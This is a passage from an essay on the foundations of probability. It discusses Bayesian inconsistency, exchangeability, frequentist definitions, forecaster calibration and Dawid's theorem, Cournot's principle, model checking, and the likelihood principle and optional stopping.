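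The problem is worse for a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, because one number can't describe the possibilities. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior for such a die that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet makes its owner ever more certain of a different one. For most combinations of prior and true distribution, in a technical sense of "most", the owner's beliefs fail to converge on the truth. The owner has no warning of this, because a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob implies that each Bayesian is certain, by their own prior, of converging on the truth.

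Bayesians replied that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) records the related complaint that one has to know the truth to construct it. Diaconis and Freedman then found that a kind of prior a working statistician had proposed could also fail. The task was to estimate a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors follow an unknown symmetric distribution. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate ends up swinging between two wrong values, one on each side of the truth, while the average of the measurements converges to the true value.

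Linero (2026) gives a simpler example in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*. An analyst wants to learn the distribution of some continuous measurements. They start with a guess and give it a weight, equivalent to a number of imaginary observations. Because they are unsure of the weight, they put a prior on it too. Their model, a Dirichlet process, predicts exact repeats among the measurements unless the weight is large. Continuous measurements never repeat exactly, so each new one is evidence for a larger weight. If the prior on the weight has a heavy tail, which can seem a modest way to express ignorance, the weight outgrows the number of real observations, and the posterior settles on the original guess whatever the true distribution is. If the tail is thin enough, the posterior converges to the true distribution.

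This undermines the general claim that data will swamp the prior. Diaconis and Freedman warn that in problems with very many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". The bent coin is unaffected, because one number covers every possibility.

This need not trouble a strict subjectivist. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* notes that a true subjective Bayesian would never change a prior merely to secure convergence, though they might realise that the prior they wrote down did not match their beliefs. Diaconis, himself a subjectivist, and Freedman agree that people who have a sharply defined prior should use it. But they think people often have only rough opinions and choose the details for mathematical convenience. They suggest inventing data sets, working out the posterior for each, and revising the prior if the results are unacceptable. This seems sensible,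 and it gives subjectivists a reason to care how a method performs over imagined repetitions, which is usually a frequentist's concern.

### Is exchangeability a belief about physics?

Suppose the first seven of ten tosses land heads and the last three land tails. Anna treats this sequence like any other with seven heads in ten tosses, but someone who suspects that the coin is slowly straightening would not. Anna would presumably say that order is irrelevant because the metal keeps its shape, the person tossing the coin hasn't changed technique, and one toss doesn't affect the next. A critic can say that these beliefs about the coin's physics amount to believing in a constant chance of heads, and that de Finetti has only renamed that chance.

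*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) describes exchangeability, in de Finetti's work, as an expression of the information a person has. He did not regard it as a physical property of the tosses. Nor did he think rationality demands it, according to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016). Someone who thinks order matters can adopt a weaker judgement that he called partial exchangeability. They might treat the tosses made before and after the coin was dropped as two separate groups, and let each group inform their expectations about the other.

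He could also point out that his critics assume at least as much. A frequentist who models the tosses as independent, with a constant probability of heads, makes an assumption that implies exchangeability. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) counts making such assumptions explicit as an advantage of the subjective theory.

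This defence works as an account of prediction. Anna can believe that the metal keeps its shape without believing in a further fact, the coin's 70% chance, and she will make the same bets as someone who believes in both. The defence works less well as an explanation of why the frequency is stable. The theorem implies that Anna is certain the frequency will settle down somewhere, but her certainty has no effect on the coin. If the frequency drifted up and down for ever, her beliefs would have been coherent but wrong. The explanation of why it doesn't drift has to come from the coin and the way people toss it, rather than from anybody's degree of belief. That explanation may not need a chance, because the bend and the range of speeds and spins that a hand produces may be enough.

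### What fact is the 70%?

The frequentist says that the 70% is a fact about the coin, but it is hard to say which fact. One difficulty is the reference class problem. As in the earlier example of a man's probability of living to 80, the frequency depends on which cases one counts. This coin lands heads about 70% of the time when thrown by hand, but a machine that repeated the exact speed and spin of Anna's next toss might get heads every time.

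Defining probability as actual frequency causes problems for single events, even when a coin has a long record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a thousand tosses can count as one trial of a thousand-toss experiment. If probability is the frequency among actual trials, and this experiment is run only once and yields 700 heads, then the probability of getting exactly 700 heads was 1. The usual calculation for a coin with a 70% chance of heads gives less than 3%.

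An endless series avoids that problem, but its limiting frequency depends on the order of the tosses. Suppose the limiting frequency of heads is 70%. If we relist the tosses so that heads and tails alternate, keeping the heads in their original order and the tails in theirs, the limiting frequency becomes 50%. The new list still includes every toss exactly once, because neither heads nor tails ever run out. A critic can also ask why the order in time should take priority over other orders. If someone tosses the coin on a train that shunts back and forth, the order along the track can give a different limit from the order in time.

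The law of large numbers states that if tosses are independent and have the same probability of heads, the frequency of heads converges on that probability with probability 1. A coin with a 70% chance of heads could in principle land heads for ever, and the law only gives that outcome probability zero. So anyone who defines probability as the number on which frequencies converge, and cites this law to explain why they converge, has used probability to define probability. Von Mises avoided this circle by making convergence part of his definition of a collective, but he then had to assume that real coins behave like collectives.

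### A frequency interpretation from 2026

Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, thinks critics have dismissed von Mises too quickly. Vervoort drops von Mises's infinite series. On his definition, an outcome has a probability only if an experimenter can repeat the trial under the same conditions and the outcome's relative frequency settles to within some precision $\delta$ as the trials go on. The probability is that frequency, give or take $\delta$. The conditions include the object, whatever sets it going and whatever registers the result. For a coin toss, these are the coin, the hand and the table.

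This gives him an answer to the reference class problem. Hand tosses and machine tosses are different experiments, so their probabilities can differ. He rejects rearranged series because a probability belongs to the results of a real experiment in the order they occur, or to a random selection from them. He regards the claim that frequencies settle down as an empirical hypothesis, about as well confirmed as any in science.

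He doesn't claim they always do. His example is an experiment in which oil droplets bounce across a vibrating film of oil. Stable frequencies appear only for narrow ranges of droplet size, vibration and viscosity, and he says the physicists spent weeks, months and possibly years finding those ranges.

The precision $\delta$ brings back some of the old circularity. Vervoort says it is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 tosses. If the coin has a 70% chance of heads, the frequency of heads will differ from 0.70 by more than $\delta$ in about 3% of all runs of 1,000 tosses. This 3% is itself a probability. To explain it as a frequency, Vervoort would need a long series of runs, which would have its own precision and its own small probability of falling outside it.

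His account of "the same conditions" also has a weakness. He writes that conditions count as identical insofar as a stable probability distribution emerges from them. We can check this after the tosses, but anyone predicting the next thousand must decide beforehand that a different room or a tired hand makes no difference. That judgement is very close to the one Anna makes when she calls the tosses exchangeable.

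Vervoort hopes to interpret Bayesian probabilities as frequencies too, and takes an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, a leading objective Bayesian. Ten machines each produce one defective part in six, and an eleventh produces one in three. If someone picks a machine's box at random and draws a defective part, the probability that it came from the eleventh machine is 1/6. Jaynes calls this the probability of a hypothesis, but Vervoort points out that a robot could repeat the whole procedure and count how often a defective part came from that machine, as with the storeroom of capsules. He conjectures that every coherent subjective interpretation can be translated into frequencies in this way, though he has checked only some of them.

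D'Agostini (2000), in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability*, gives an example of a probability that seems not to translate into a frequency. Six boxes each hold five balls, with no white balls in the first, one in the second, and so on up to five. Someone picks a box at random, draws a white ball and puts it back. Everyone agrees that the probability of white on the next draw is now 73%. But as draws from that box continue, the frequency of white will approach 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, never 73%. D'Agostini concludes that the 73% describes a state of mind, not a property of the box.

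A frequentist can reply that he has repeated the wrong experiment. If we pick a new box each time and keep only the cases in which the first ball is white, the second ball is white in 73% of them. The reply is correct, but it depends on the box being picked at random from a known set, and the bent coin was not. Before the first toss, Anna can give heads 50% and bet on it, while Vervoort can say only that the coin has some probability of heads that nobody knows yet.

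Vervoort accepts such limits. He assigns no probability to a dictator starting a world war, or to Newton's theory being right, because neither is the outcome of a repeatable experiment. D'Agostini thinks this restriction leaves out most of what physicists want from an experiment. He argues that they run it to narrow the range in which they are confident some quantity lies, such as the mass of the top quark, rather than to predict the detector's next signal.

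## A weather forecaster's record: whether a degree of belief can be tested

A forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 70%, and tomorrow is dry. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since 70% allowed for a dry day, and rain wouldn't have proved the forecast right. A single day's weather can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Critics conclude that a degree of belief has no empirical content, and that the 70% describes the forecaster rather than the weather. The statistician Philip Dawid greatly admires de Finetti, but in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004) he thinks subjective probability needs some further link with external reality if it is to be more than "a branch of Psychology".

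Frequentists and believers in chance have the same difficulty. Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation, but he conceded in the 1930s that no observation strictly refutes a statement of probability. Even a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, makes the same point about p-values, since even a tiny one doesn't logically contradict the hypothesis. Popper's later propensity theory doesn't help, because no instrument can measure the propensity of one toss to land heads. Dawid thinks Popper should have classed it as metaphysics.

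### A hundred forecasts

A single forecast can't be tested, but a long record seems easier to test. Suppose the forecaster says 70% on each of 100 days and it rains on 50 of them. If we treat the days as independent, each with a 70% chance of rain, we should expect 70 rainy days, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 4.6$. The shortfall of 20 days is 4.4 standard deviations, and the probability of 50 or fewer rainy days is about 1 in 45,000.

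A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% probability, on about 30% of the days given 30%, and so on. This one is badly calibrated. We can also score each forecast by counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, then squaring the difference between forecast and outcome, so that lower scores are better. Each rainy day scores $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and each dry day $0.7^2 = 0.49$, for an average of 0.29. Someone who said 50% every day would have done better, with an average of 0.25.

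This penalty rewards honesty. Someone who believes in rain to degree $p$ but announces $q$ expects a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The forecaster who believed 70% expected a penalty of 0.21, and would have expected 0.25 from saying 50%.

If $p$ is instead the share of days on which it rained, the same formula gives the actual average penalty, $0.25 + 0.04$. The 0.04 comes from bad calibration. The 0.25 comes from giving the same forecast every day, and the rival at 50% incurs it too, despite being perfectly calibrated. A third forecaster who said 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one would have scored 0.01, although both numbers are ten percentage points away from the actual frequencies. Good calibration is therefore not enough to make forecasts useful.

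De Finetti also used squared penalties to argue for coherence without relying on bets. Suppose someone gives rain 70% and no rain 50%. The two penalties add up to 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Changing the forecasts to 60% and 40% lowers both totals, to 0.32 and 0.72. No change to a coherent pair of forecasts lowers both totals. But 70% and 30% is a coherent pair, and so is 1% and 99%, and this argument, like the Dutch book, gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

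### Dawid's theorem

A subjectivist may object to treating the days as independent. Suppose the forecaster has to issue all 100 forecasts on 1 June, and thinks the summer is equally likely to be wet, with rain on 90% of days, or drier, with rain on 50%. The forecaster can coherently give every day a 70% chance of rain while expecting either about 90 rainy days or about 50, so 50 rainy days would not be surprising.

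Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster who knows all the earlier outcomes always expects to be well calibrated, while one who doesn't know them expects it only under certain conditions. In a drier summer, the forecaster from 1 June would move close to 50% within a couple of weeks if allowed to revise as the results came in.

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved a theorem about forecasters who learn after each forecast whether it rained. The theorem covers any rule that picks days using only what the forecaster knows the day before. The rule might pick every day, every day after a dry one, or every day with a forecast near 70%. If it picks infinitely many days, a coherent forecaster must be certain that the gap between the average forecast on those days and the share of them with rain will shrink to zero.

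Let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains on day $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the forecast made the day before. Given everything known at the time, the forecaster's expected value for the error $Y_i - p_i$ is zero, since otherwise the forecaster would have announced a different number. Earlier errors therefore don't change the expected value of the next one, so the errors are uncorrelated. Each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of $n$ errors has a variance of at most $1/(4n)$. After 10,000 days, the standard deviation of the average is at most half a percentage point. Dawid's proof extends this to an infinite sequence of forecasts.

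The theorem shows that the subjectivist's excuse fails in the original example, provided the forecaster heard each day's result. Someone who says 70% every day, whatever has happened so far, is treating the days as independent. To be coherent, that person must give such a bad record a probability of at most about 1 in 45,000.

### Why certainty is embarrassing

Dawid reported that experienced weather forecasters were generally well calibrated. But coherence seems to require forecasters to be completely confident in their own calibration, and he thought no realistic forecaster would be.

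Dawid concluded that it is incoherent for forecasters to correct their forecasts to match their past record, however strong the evidence of miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster notices that over many years it has rained on only half of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and so wants to say 50% the next time 70% feels right. The forecaster already knew the record when arriving at 70%, so the correction would give one event two probabilities on the same evidence.

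This conflicts with regularity, the rule against giving a possible event zero probability, which the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule. Dawid was willing to exempt events that we can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board. But bad calibration is too common to ignore. He wrote that the conflict had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

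Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but did not think it created a crisis. To have the beliefs it describes, a forecaster would have to anticipate every future observation and every new meteorological theory, and decide in advance how to respond to each. Nobody can do that, but someone who had would already have decided what to forecast after a terrible record, and Kadane asked why that person should change anything when the record occurred. His reply is consistent, but it relies on an ideal forecaster who is very unlike any real one.

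Dawid had left open whether some coherent forecaster could stay calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could. The philosopher Gordon Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, explains the problem by imagining that the weather depends on the forecast. It snows whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, and stays clear otherwise. Forecasts of 50% or more are then always too high, and lower forecasts are always too low.

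Belot also proves that such failures are typical in a sense taken from topology. Imagine two players writing an endless weather record, taking turns to add as many days as they like. One wants the forecaster to be calibrated, and the other, the spoiler, wants to prevent it. On each turn, the spoiler can keep adding the weather that the forecaster least expects until the average error on either the high-forecast days or the low-forecast days is at least 25 percentage points. The spoiler can do this on every turn, so the errors never settle to zero. Mathematicians regard a set of sequences as small if a spoiler can always keep the result out of it, so for every forecaster, the set of weather sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated is small.

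Forecasters who aren't Bayesians fail just as often, but Belot (2013) objects that only Bayesians have to be certain they will succeed. *Bayesian Orgulity*, whose title uses an old word for pride, argues that Bayesianism makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. A Bayesian who knows that a set of prior beliefs fails on most possible sequences in this sense can't adopt it and still admit even a small chance of failing.

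But "typical" in Belot's sense doesn't mean probable. The spoiler could also add very long runs of snowy days and then even longer runs of clear ones, so that the frequency of snow swings between nearly 0% and nearly 100% forever. Sequences like this are typical too, yet hardly anyone expects a bent coin to produce one. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) similarly objects that Belot's topological standard itself requires extreme opinions about how frequencies behave. This seems a strong answer to the claim that Bayesians ought to expect failure, though it doesn't explain why they should be certain of success.

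Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, argues that Bayesians can avoid that certainty by rejecting countable additivity. This principle extends the addition rule for probabilities to infinitely many events, and de Finetti rejected it. But the bound on average errors over a finite period doesn't depend on countable additivity if the forecaster learns only whether each day was wet or dry. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, such a forecaster must still give a probability of at most 1% to an average error above five percentage points. Elga's reply therefore allows humility about the infinite long run, but very little about a period of that length. Belot objects to the claim that rationality requires these beliefs, and sees no special problem for a pragmatic statistician.

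### Cournot's principle

In 1982 Dawid himself answered that forecasters should treat their beliefs as doctors treat a computer program for medical diagnosis, using them while they work and replacing them when they don't. His 2004 paper develops this idea by combining de Finetti's views with Popper's. Dawid treats probability as a purely theoretical term with no direct counterpart in the physical world. In his account, a theory is connected to the world only through events to which it gives probability 1. If an observer names such an event in advance and it doesn't happen, the theory has failed.

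The idea goes back to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713, and Émile Borel called it "the single law of chance". It is usually named after the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who stated a version in 1843. In its practical form, Cournot's principle is that we may assume an event given a very small probability in advance will not happen, so if it does happen, that counts against the theory.

The words "in advance" are essential. Under the 70% forecasts, even the most probable exact sequence of 100 days, rain every day, has a probability of only about 3 in 10 quadrillion, so whatever sequence occurs will have been extremely improbable. We therefore can't search the record afterwards for an improbable feature and count it as evidence against the forecaster.

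Bets provide one way to choose a test in advance. A gambler starts with $1 and never risks more than he has. Each day he spends two-sevenths of his money on tickets that cost 30 cents each, the forecaster's own price, and pay $1 if it stays dry. His money grows by two-thirds on a dry day and shrinks by two-sevenths on a rainy one. After 50 dry days and 50 rainy days, he has about $6,100. The forecaster considers every bet fair, and the probability of ever turning $1 into $6,100 through fair bets is at most 1 in 6,100. De Finetti defined degrees of belief by prices like these, so it seems reasonable to use the same prices to test them.

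The test also works when the forecast changes every day, so it doesn't need von Mises's repetitions under constant conditions. But somebody still has to decide how small a probability is too small. If 45,000 forecasters had been right to say 70% every day, we should expect about one of them to have a record this bad. Dawid avoids choosing a threshold by using only probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, but then a conclusive test typically needs infinitely many observations, which he admits is a serious difficulty. (The physicist David Deutsch would go further and remove probability from the testing of theories altogether.)

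### Does objective probability come back?

Someone who accepts Cournot's principle can still agree with de Finetti that no experience proves tomorrow's 70% forecast right or wrong. But they must accept that experience can count against a long series of forecasts, which is a substantial concession to the frequentist.

Suppose two forecasters each use a rule that a computer could follow, and both stay calibrated on every set of days that a computable rule could select in advance. Dawid proved that their forecasts for the actual weather must then converge, however different their opinions were at the start. He suggests that these shared probabilities might be considered to have some objective existence.

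This is still much less than Lewis or Popper meant by chance. Changing a single forecast in an endless series, say from 70% to 20%, wouldn't make the series fail, so the test doesn't determine the probability for any particular day. The probabilities that pass the test also depend on the information available. A forecaster with satellite pictures and one who knows only past rainfall can both be well calibrated while giving different probabilities for tomorrow, and a third who knew enough physics might rightly give only 0 or 100%. Dawid adds that no computable procedure can find the successful forecasts for every possible weather record, and for some records there are none.

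So Cournot's principle restores objective success and failure without requiring objective chances. A strict subjectivist can treat it as a policy for when to reconsider one's beliefs. Frequentists need it too, since Vervoort must at some point treat the small probability of a run outside his margin $\delta$ as negligible. The principle doesn't explain why some forecasts keep passing. A believer in chance will say that forecasts of radioactive decay keep passing because the atoms really have the chances that physicists assign to them, and the principle neither supports that explanation nor rules it out.

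### Throwing away a Bayesian model

Many working Bayesians have adopted an attitude close to Dawid's without worrying much about infinite sequences. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that after computing the posterior, the analyst should use the fitted model to simulate new data sets, compare them with the real one, and change the model if they differ in ways that matter. Statisticians call this comparison a posterior predictive check.

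Suppose a Bayesian treats 100 days of weather as exchangeable, starts with a uniform prior for the frequency of rain, and observes 50 rainy days followed by 50 dry ones. The posterior settles near 50%. Records simulated from the fitted model switch between wet and dry about 49 times on average, while the real record switches once. Updating could never have revealed this mismatch, because under exchangeability the order of the days doesn't affect the posterior.

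Gelman and Shalizi describe a similar experience with a model of voting and income in the American states. Their first version assumed that the gap between rich and poor voters was the same in every state. When they plotted the survey answers, the answers didn't match the model's curves. They then let the gap vary by state and found that it was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

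They regard the prior as part of the model, open to the same tests, and think it needn't represent anyone's beliefs. Most statisticians don't believe that any version of their model is exactly true, so their degree of belief that some version is true would be 0, while the prior gives this a probability of 1. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, a leading critic of Bayesian philosophy, welcomes this approach and calls it a kind of "error statistical Bayesianism" in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016).

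A strict subjectivist replies that such checks have no place in Bayes' theorem. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who held that pure significance tests, which compare a model with data without naming a rival, "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". Someone who thought wet days might come in blocks should have given that possibility a prior probability, which the data would then have raised in the ordinary way. Someone who gave it none has no Bayesian reason to change their mind. Gelman and Shalizi report meeting Bayesians who wouldn't check their models at all because they considered the models subjective by definition.

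The strict reply is correct about what Bayes' theorem permits, but it requires a complete list of possibilities before the data arrive. Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can say how probable the data would be under a theory nobody has thought of. Gelman and Shalizi point out that by the early twentieth century, physicists knew from the orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and other evidence that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. A strict Bayesian who later came to believe in relativity would need to have given it a positive probability before hearing of it.

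The psychologist John Kruschke (2012) agrees that checks are important for escaping the original set of models, but thinks the analyst should follow them with a Bayesian analysis of a larger model that includes the new possibility. In the weather example, that would mean adding a number for how strongly one day's weather depends on the day before. The analyst can then use Bayes' theorem to estimate that number, but must first notice the block of rain and think of adding the number to the model. Gelman (2012), in *Incoherence of Bayesian data analysis*, concedes that his own cycle of building and checking models needs this kind of outside human intervention, which he considers a fundamental problem.

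## An experiment stopped at a convenient moment: whether the design affects the evidence

Gelman and Shalizi's model checks, like frequentist tests, rely on results that could have occurred but didn't. A frequentist's verdict can therefore depend on the experimenter's plan, even when the plan didn't affect what happened.

Suppose Anna and Ben toss a coin together to find out whether it favours heads. They get nine heads and three tails, with the third tail on the last toss. Anna had planned to make 12 tosses, while Ben had planned to stop at the third tail. A fair coin gives three or fewer tails in 12 tosses with probability 299/4096, so Anna's one-sided p-value is 0.073. For Ben, a result is at least this extreme if the third tail takes 12 or more tosses, which happens when the first 11 include at most two tails. The probability of that is 67/2048, so his p-value is 0.033. The result is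 therefore significant at the 5% level under Ben's plan but not under Anna's.

### The likelihood principle

If the coin's chance of heads is $\theta$, the probability of nine heads and three tails under Anna's plan is $220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$, because three tails can fall among 12 tosses in 220 ways. Under Ben's plan it is $55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$, because the last toss must be a tail and the other two tails can fall among the first 11 tosses in 55 ways. Anna's likelihood is four times Ben's at every value of $\theta$, so the ratio of the likelihoods of any two values is the same under both plans. For example, a 75% chance of heads makes the result about 4.8 times as probable as a fair coin does under either plan.

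The likelihood principle is the claim that all the evidence the data give about a parameter lies in the likelihood, and that constant factors like 220 and 55 don't matter. If it is right, Anna and Ben have exactly the same evidence. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) uses the same numbers as a classic illustration of the principle, and points out that Bayesian inference obeys it by design. Writing $c$ for the constant and $p(\theta)$ for the prior, Bayes' theorem gives

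$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)\,c\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3}{\int_0^1 p(t)\,c\,t^9(1-t)^3\,dt},$$

and $c$ cancels. A subjective Bayesian with a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.046 to a bias towards tails, whichever plan was in force. A different prior would give a different number, but again the same one for both plans.

The argument extends to any rule under which the decision to stop depends only on the results so far. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) explain in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* that the recorded results then logically imply that the experiment stopped when it did. Someone who knows the results learns nothing more about the coin from hearing that the tossing ended. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) treats such rules as a special case of what statisticians call non-informative stopping rules. Informative rules do matter to a Bayesian, but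 realistic examples are hard to find. The psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage could think only of a man who wants to know how often lions drink at a pool and stops counting because the lions chase him away.

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that frequentists should accept the likelihood principle too, because it follows from weaker principles that many of them already hold. One is that if a coin flip decides which of two instruments to use, only the instrument actually used matters to the evidence. Mayo disputes the derivation, and her *Rejoinder* (2014) answers statisticians who had commented on her criticism. In a post on her blog, Error Statistics (2025), Mayo reports that the statistician Roderick Little discusses her criticism in a new book but does not seem convinced by it.

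This dispute is about method, since both sides can agree that the coin has a physical chance of heads.

### Testing until something turns up

Frequentists object that ignoring the stopping rule lets a persistent experimenter prove almost anything. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good treatments, tests for a difference at the 5% level as the data come in, and stops at the first significant result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the probability of wrongly declaring a difference as 14% with five equally spaced tests, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. With 1,000 tests it is 53%, and with unlimited tests it approaches certainty. Each test is another chance of a false positive, and the observed difference between the treatments, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating however much data the researcher collects.

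Doctors have good reason to look at a trial's results early, since they don't want to keep giving patients an inferior drug. Of the 40 cancer trials in Pocock's survey, 33 had analysed interim results, and most of those whose reports addressed stopping rules had none. His remedy is to plan the number of looks and use a stricter significance threshold at each. With five looks, a threshold of 1.58% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

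Pocock tried this on a real lymphoma trial, supposing that its organisers had planned five analyses. By the last one, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value for a single test of those figures is about 0.039, which is too high for the stricter threshold, so he called the difference "interesting but inconclusive". If the organisers had planned a single analysis of the 126 patients, the same figures would have counted as significant.

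Peter Armitage, an expert on sequential medical trials, raised the objection with Savage at a 1959 forum. If an experimenter deliberately stops when the data have moved far enough from his hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that."

Mayo turns this into a general requirement on evidence. In *Severe Testing* (2019) she argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. Someone who tests a fair coin once at the 5% level will avoid a false claim of bias 95% of the time, but this falls to about 81% with ten looks at the accumulating data, and to zero with unlimited looks. By her standard, a bias found with unlimited looks is no evidence that the coin is biased, because the test was bound to find one. Mayo doesn't object to all persistence, since someone who tries keys until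 one opens the lock isn't misled when it does.

The Bayesian statistician I. J. Good liked to joke that a frequentist can cheat by stopping an experiment while ahead and pretending to have a plane to catch. In *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), another post on Error Statistics, Mayo recalls asking him why the lesson wasn't that the Bayesian is allowed to cheat. Frequentists have to report the error rate of the whole procedure, while Bayesians may ignore how many times the experimenter tried. Good said he had never thought of it that way.

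### How far a persistent experimenter can mislead a Bayesian

Bayesians have a mathematical reply. Suppose the rival to "the coin is fair" has a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1. If the coin is fair, the probability that the Bayes factor against fairness ever reaches $k$ is at most $1/k$, however often the experimenter looks at the data. An experimenter who tosses a fair coin and waits for a Bayes factor of 20 against fairness has at most a 5% chance of ever seeing one.

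The reason is the same one that limited the gambler who bet against the weather forecaster. The Bayes factor starts at 1, and if the coin is fair, its expected value after each toss equals its value before that toss. With a uniform prior, for example, someone who has seen one head gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads. Another head multiplies the Bayes factor by 4/3 and a tail multiplies it by 2/3, and those average to 1. If the experimenter stops when the factor reaches $k$, and the probability of reaching it is $q$, the average final Bayes factor is at least $qk$. That average can't exceed 1, so $q$ is at most $1/k$.

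*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) checks the bound in 10,000 simulated experiments with a fair coin. Each experiment stopped when a likelihood ratio reached 20, or after 500 tosses. The test wrongly rejected the fair coin in 4.2% of the experiments when the rival hypothesis was fixed in advance, and in 22.5% when the rival was the chance of heads that best fitted the tosses so far. A prior protects against optional stopping partly because it commits the analyst to a rival before seeing the data.

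For a Bayesian, a result that barely reaches the 5% level is also weaker evidence in a longer experiment. With 532 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two-sided p-value is 0.046, but a Bayesian whose rival hypothesis treats all chances of heads as equally likely finds that the tosses favour a fair coin by about 3.3 to 1. An experimenter who got this result by tossing until the p-value fell below 5% would therefore not have misled this Bayesian.

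The guarantee depends on the prior. Armitage pointed out that it fails for a Bayesian who estimates the average of some measurements and treats every possible average, however large, as equally probable. This prior is improper because its total is infinite. The Bayesian's 95% range then coincides with the frequentist's 95% interval, so an experimenter who samples until the range excludes zero will eventually succeed even if zero is the true value. James Berger and Robert Wolpert, whose book *The Likelihood Principle* is a standard defence, conceded that this stopping rule makes the Bayesian perceive an effect, but replied that the Bayesian is misled only "from a frequentist viewpoint". That is hard to accept when zero is the true value and the Bayesian has given 95% probability to a range that excludes it.

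The bound also needs an exact hypothesis, such as a 50% chance of heads. De Heide and Grünwald note in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017) that when the hypothesis covers a range of values, the bound holds for every value in the range only in special cases.

Hendriksen and colleagues prove another guarantee, which the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder had noticed in simulations. Suppose half of all coins are fair and the others have chances of heads spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Experiments that stop with a Bayes factor of exactly 10 in favor of bias will then involve, on average, ten biased coins for every fair one, whatever the stopping rule. So a Bayesian can believe the final odds without asking why the tossing stopped.

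But that average covers coins that come in the proportions the prior describes. De Heide and Grünwald simulated trials of a fertiliser whose true effect they fixed instead of drawing it from the prior. The reported odds were slightly off when the number of plants was set in advance, and badly off when the simulated researcher stopped at 10 to 1. Trials that stopped early tended to overstate the evidence. They conclude that optional stopping is safe for people who sincerely believe their priors, but risky for the many who choose a prior for convenience. Even sincere believers should worry a little, because optional stopping makes their conclusions more sensitive to a prior they can specify only roughly.

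Frequentists can use the $1/k$ bound too, because it limits how often a procedure errs. Some now report e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true and so obey a similar bound. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes handling optional stopping satisfactorily as a major motivation for modern work on sequential data. A frequentist can therefore let people stop an experiment when they like without accepting the likelihood principle.

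### Private intentions

The other Bayesian reply is that an experimenter's plans are irrelevant to what the coin did. The statistician George Barnard pressed this argument on Savage in 1952, saying that the design of such an experiment is an intention locked up inside the experimenter's head. By the 1959 forum Barnard had changed his mind. Savage said he had never been comfortable with the argument, but he kept its conclusion. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach later used the argument against significance tests in general, arguing that scientists don't normally consider personal intentions when judging how well data support a hypothesis.

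Mayo answers that every design reflects somebody's intentions, but that doesn't make the design's effects private. A researcher who tries again after each failure has done something different from one who tests once. If the plan is open-ended, no possible outcome counts in favour of the fair coin.

Berger and Wolpert tried to show that this position leads to absurdity. They imagined a researcher who would have continued after a disappointing result, but only if a grant came through, and argued that the p-value would then have to depend on the probability of getting the grant. Mayo calls this "crazy". On her account, the p-value depends on the protocol the researcher actually followed, so a researcher who planned 100 observations, made them and got a p-value of 0.02 can report 0.02, even if a worse result might have tempted them to continue.

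This seems right for a clinical trial with a written protocol. It doesn't settle the case of Anna and Ben, who followed two protocols at once with the same 12 tosses. Nothing that happened to the coin favours 0.073 over 0.033. Ben's rule wasn't designed to find a bias either. His p-value is lower only because the more extreme results he might have seen were experiments lasting 13 or more tosses, while Anna's were 10, 11 or 12 heads. Demanding severity is persuasive when the stopping rule selects for a particular conclusion, as Armitage's does, but it is much less clear why severity should separate Anna's result from Ben's.

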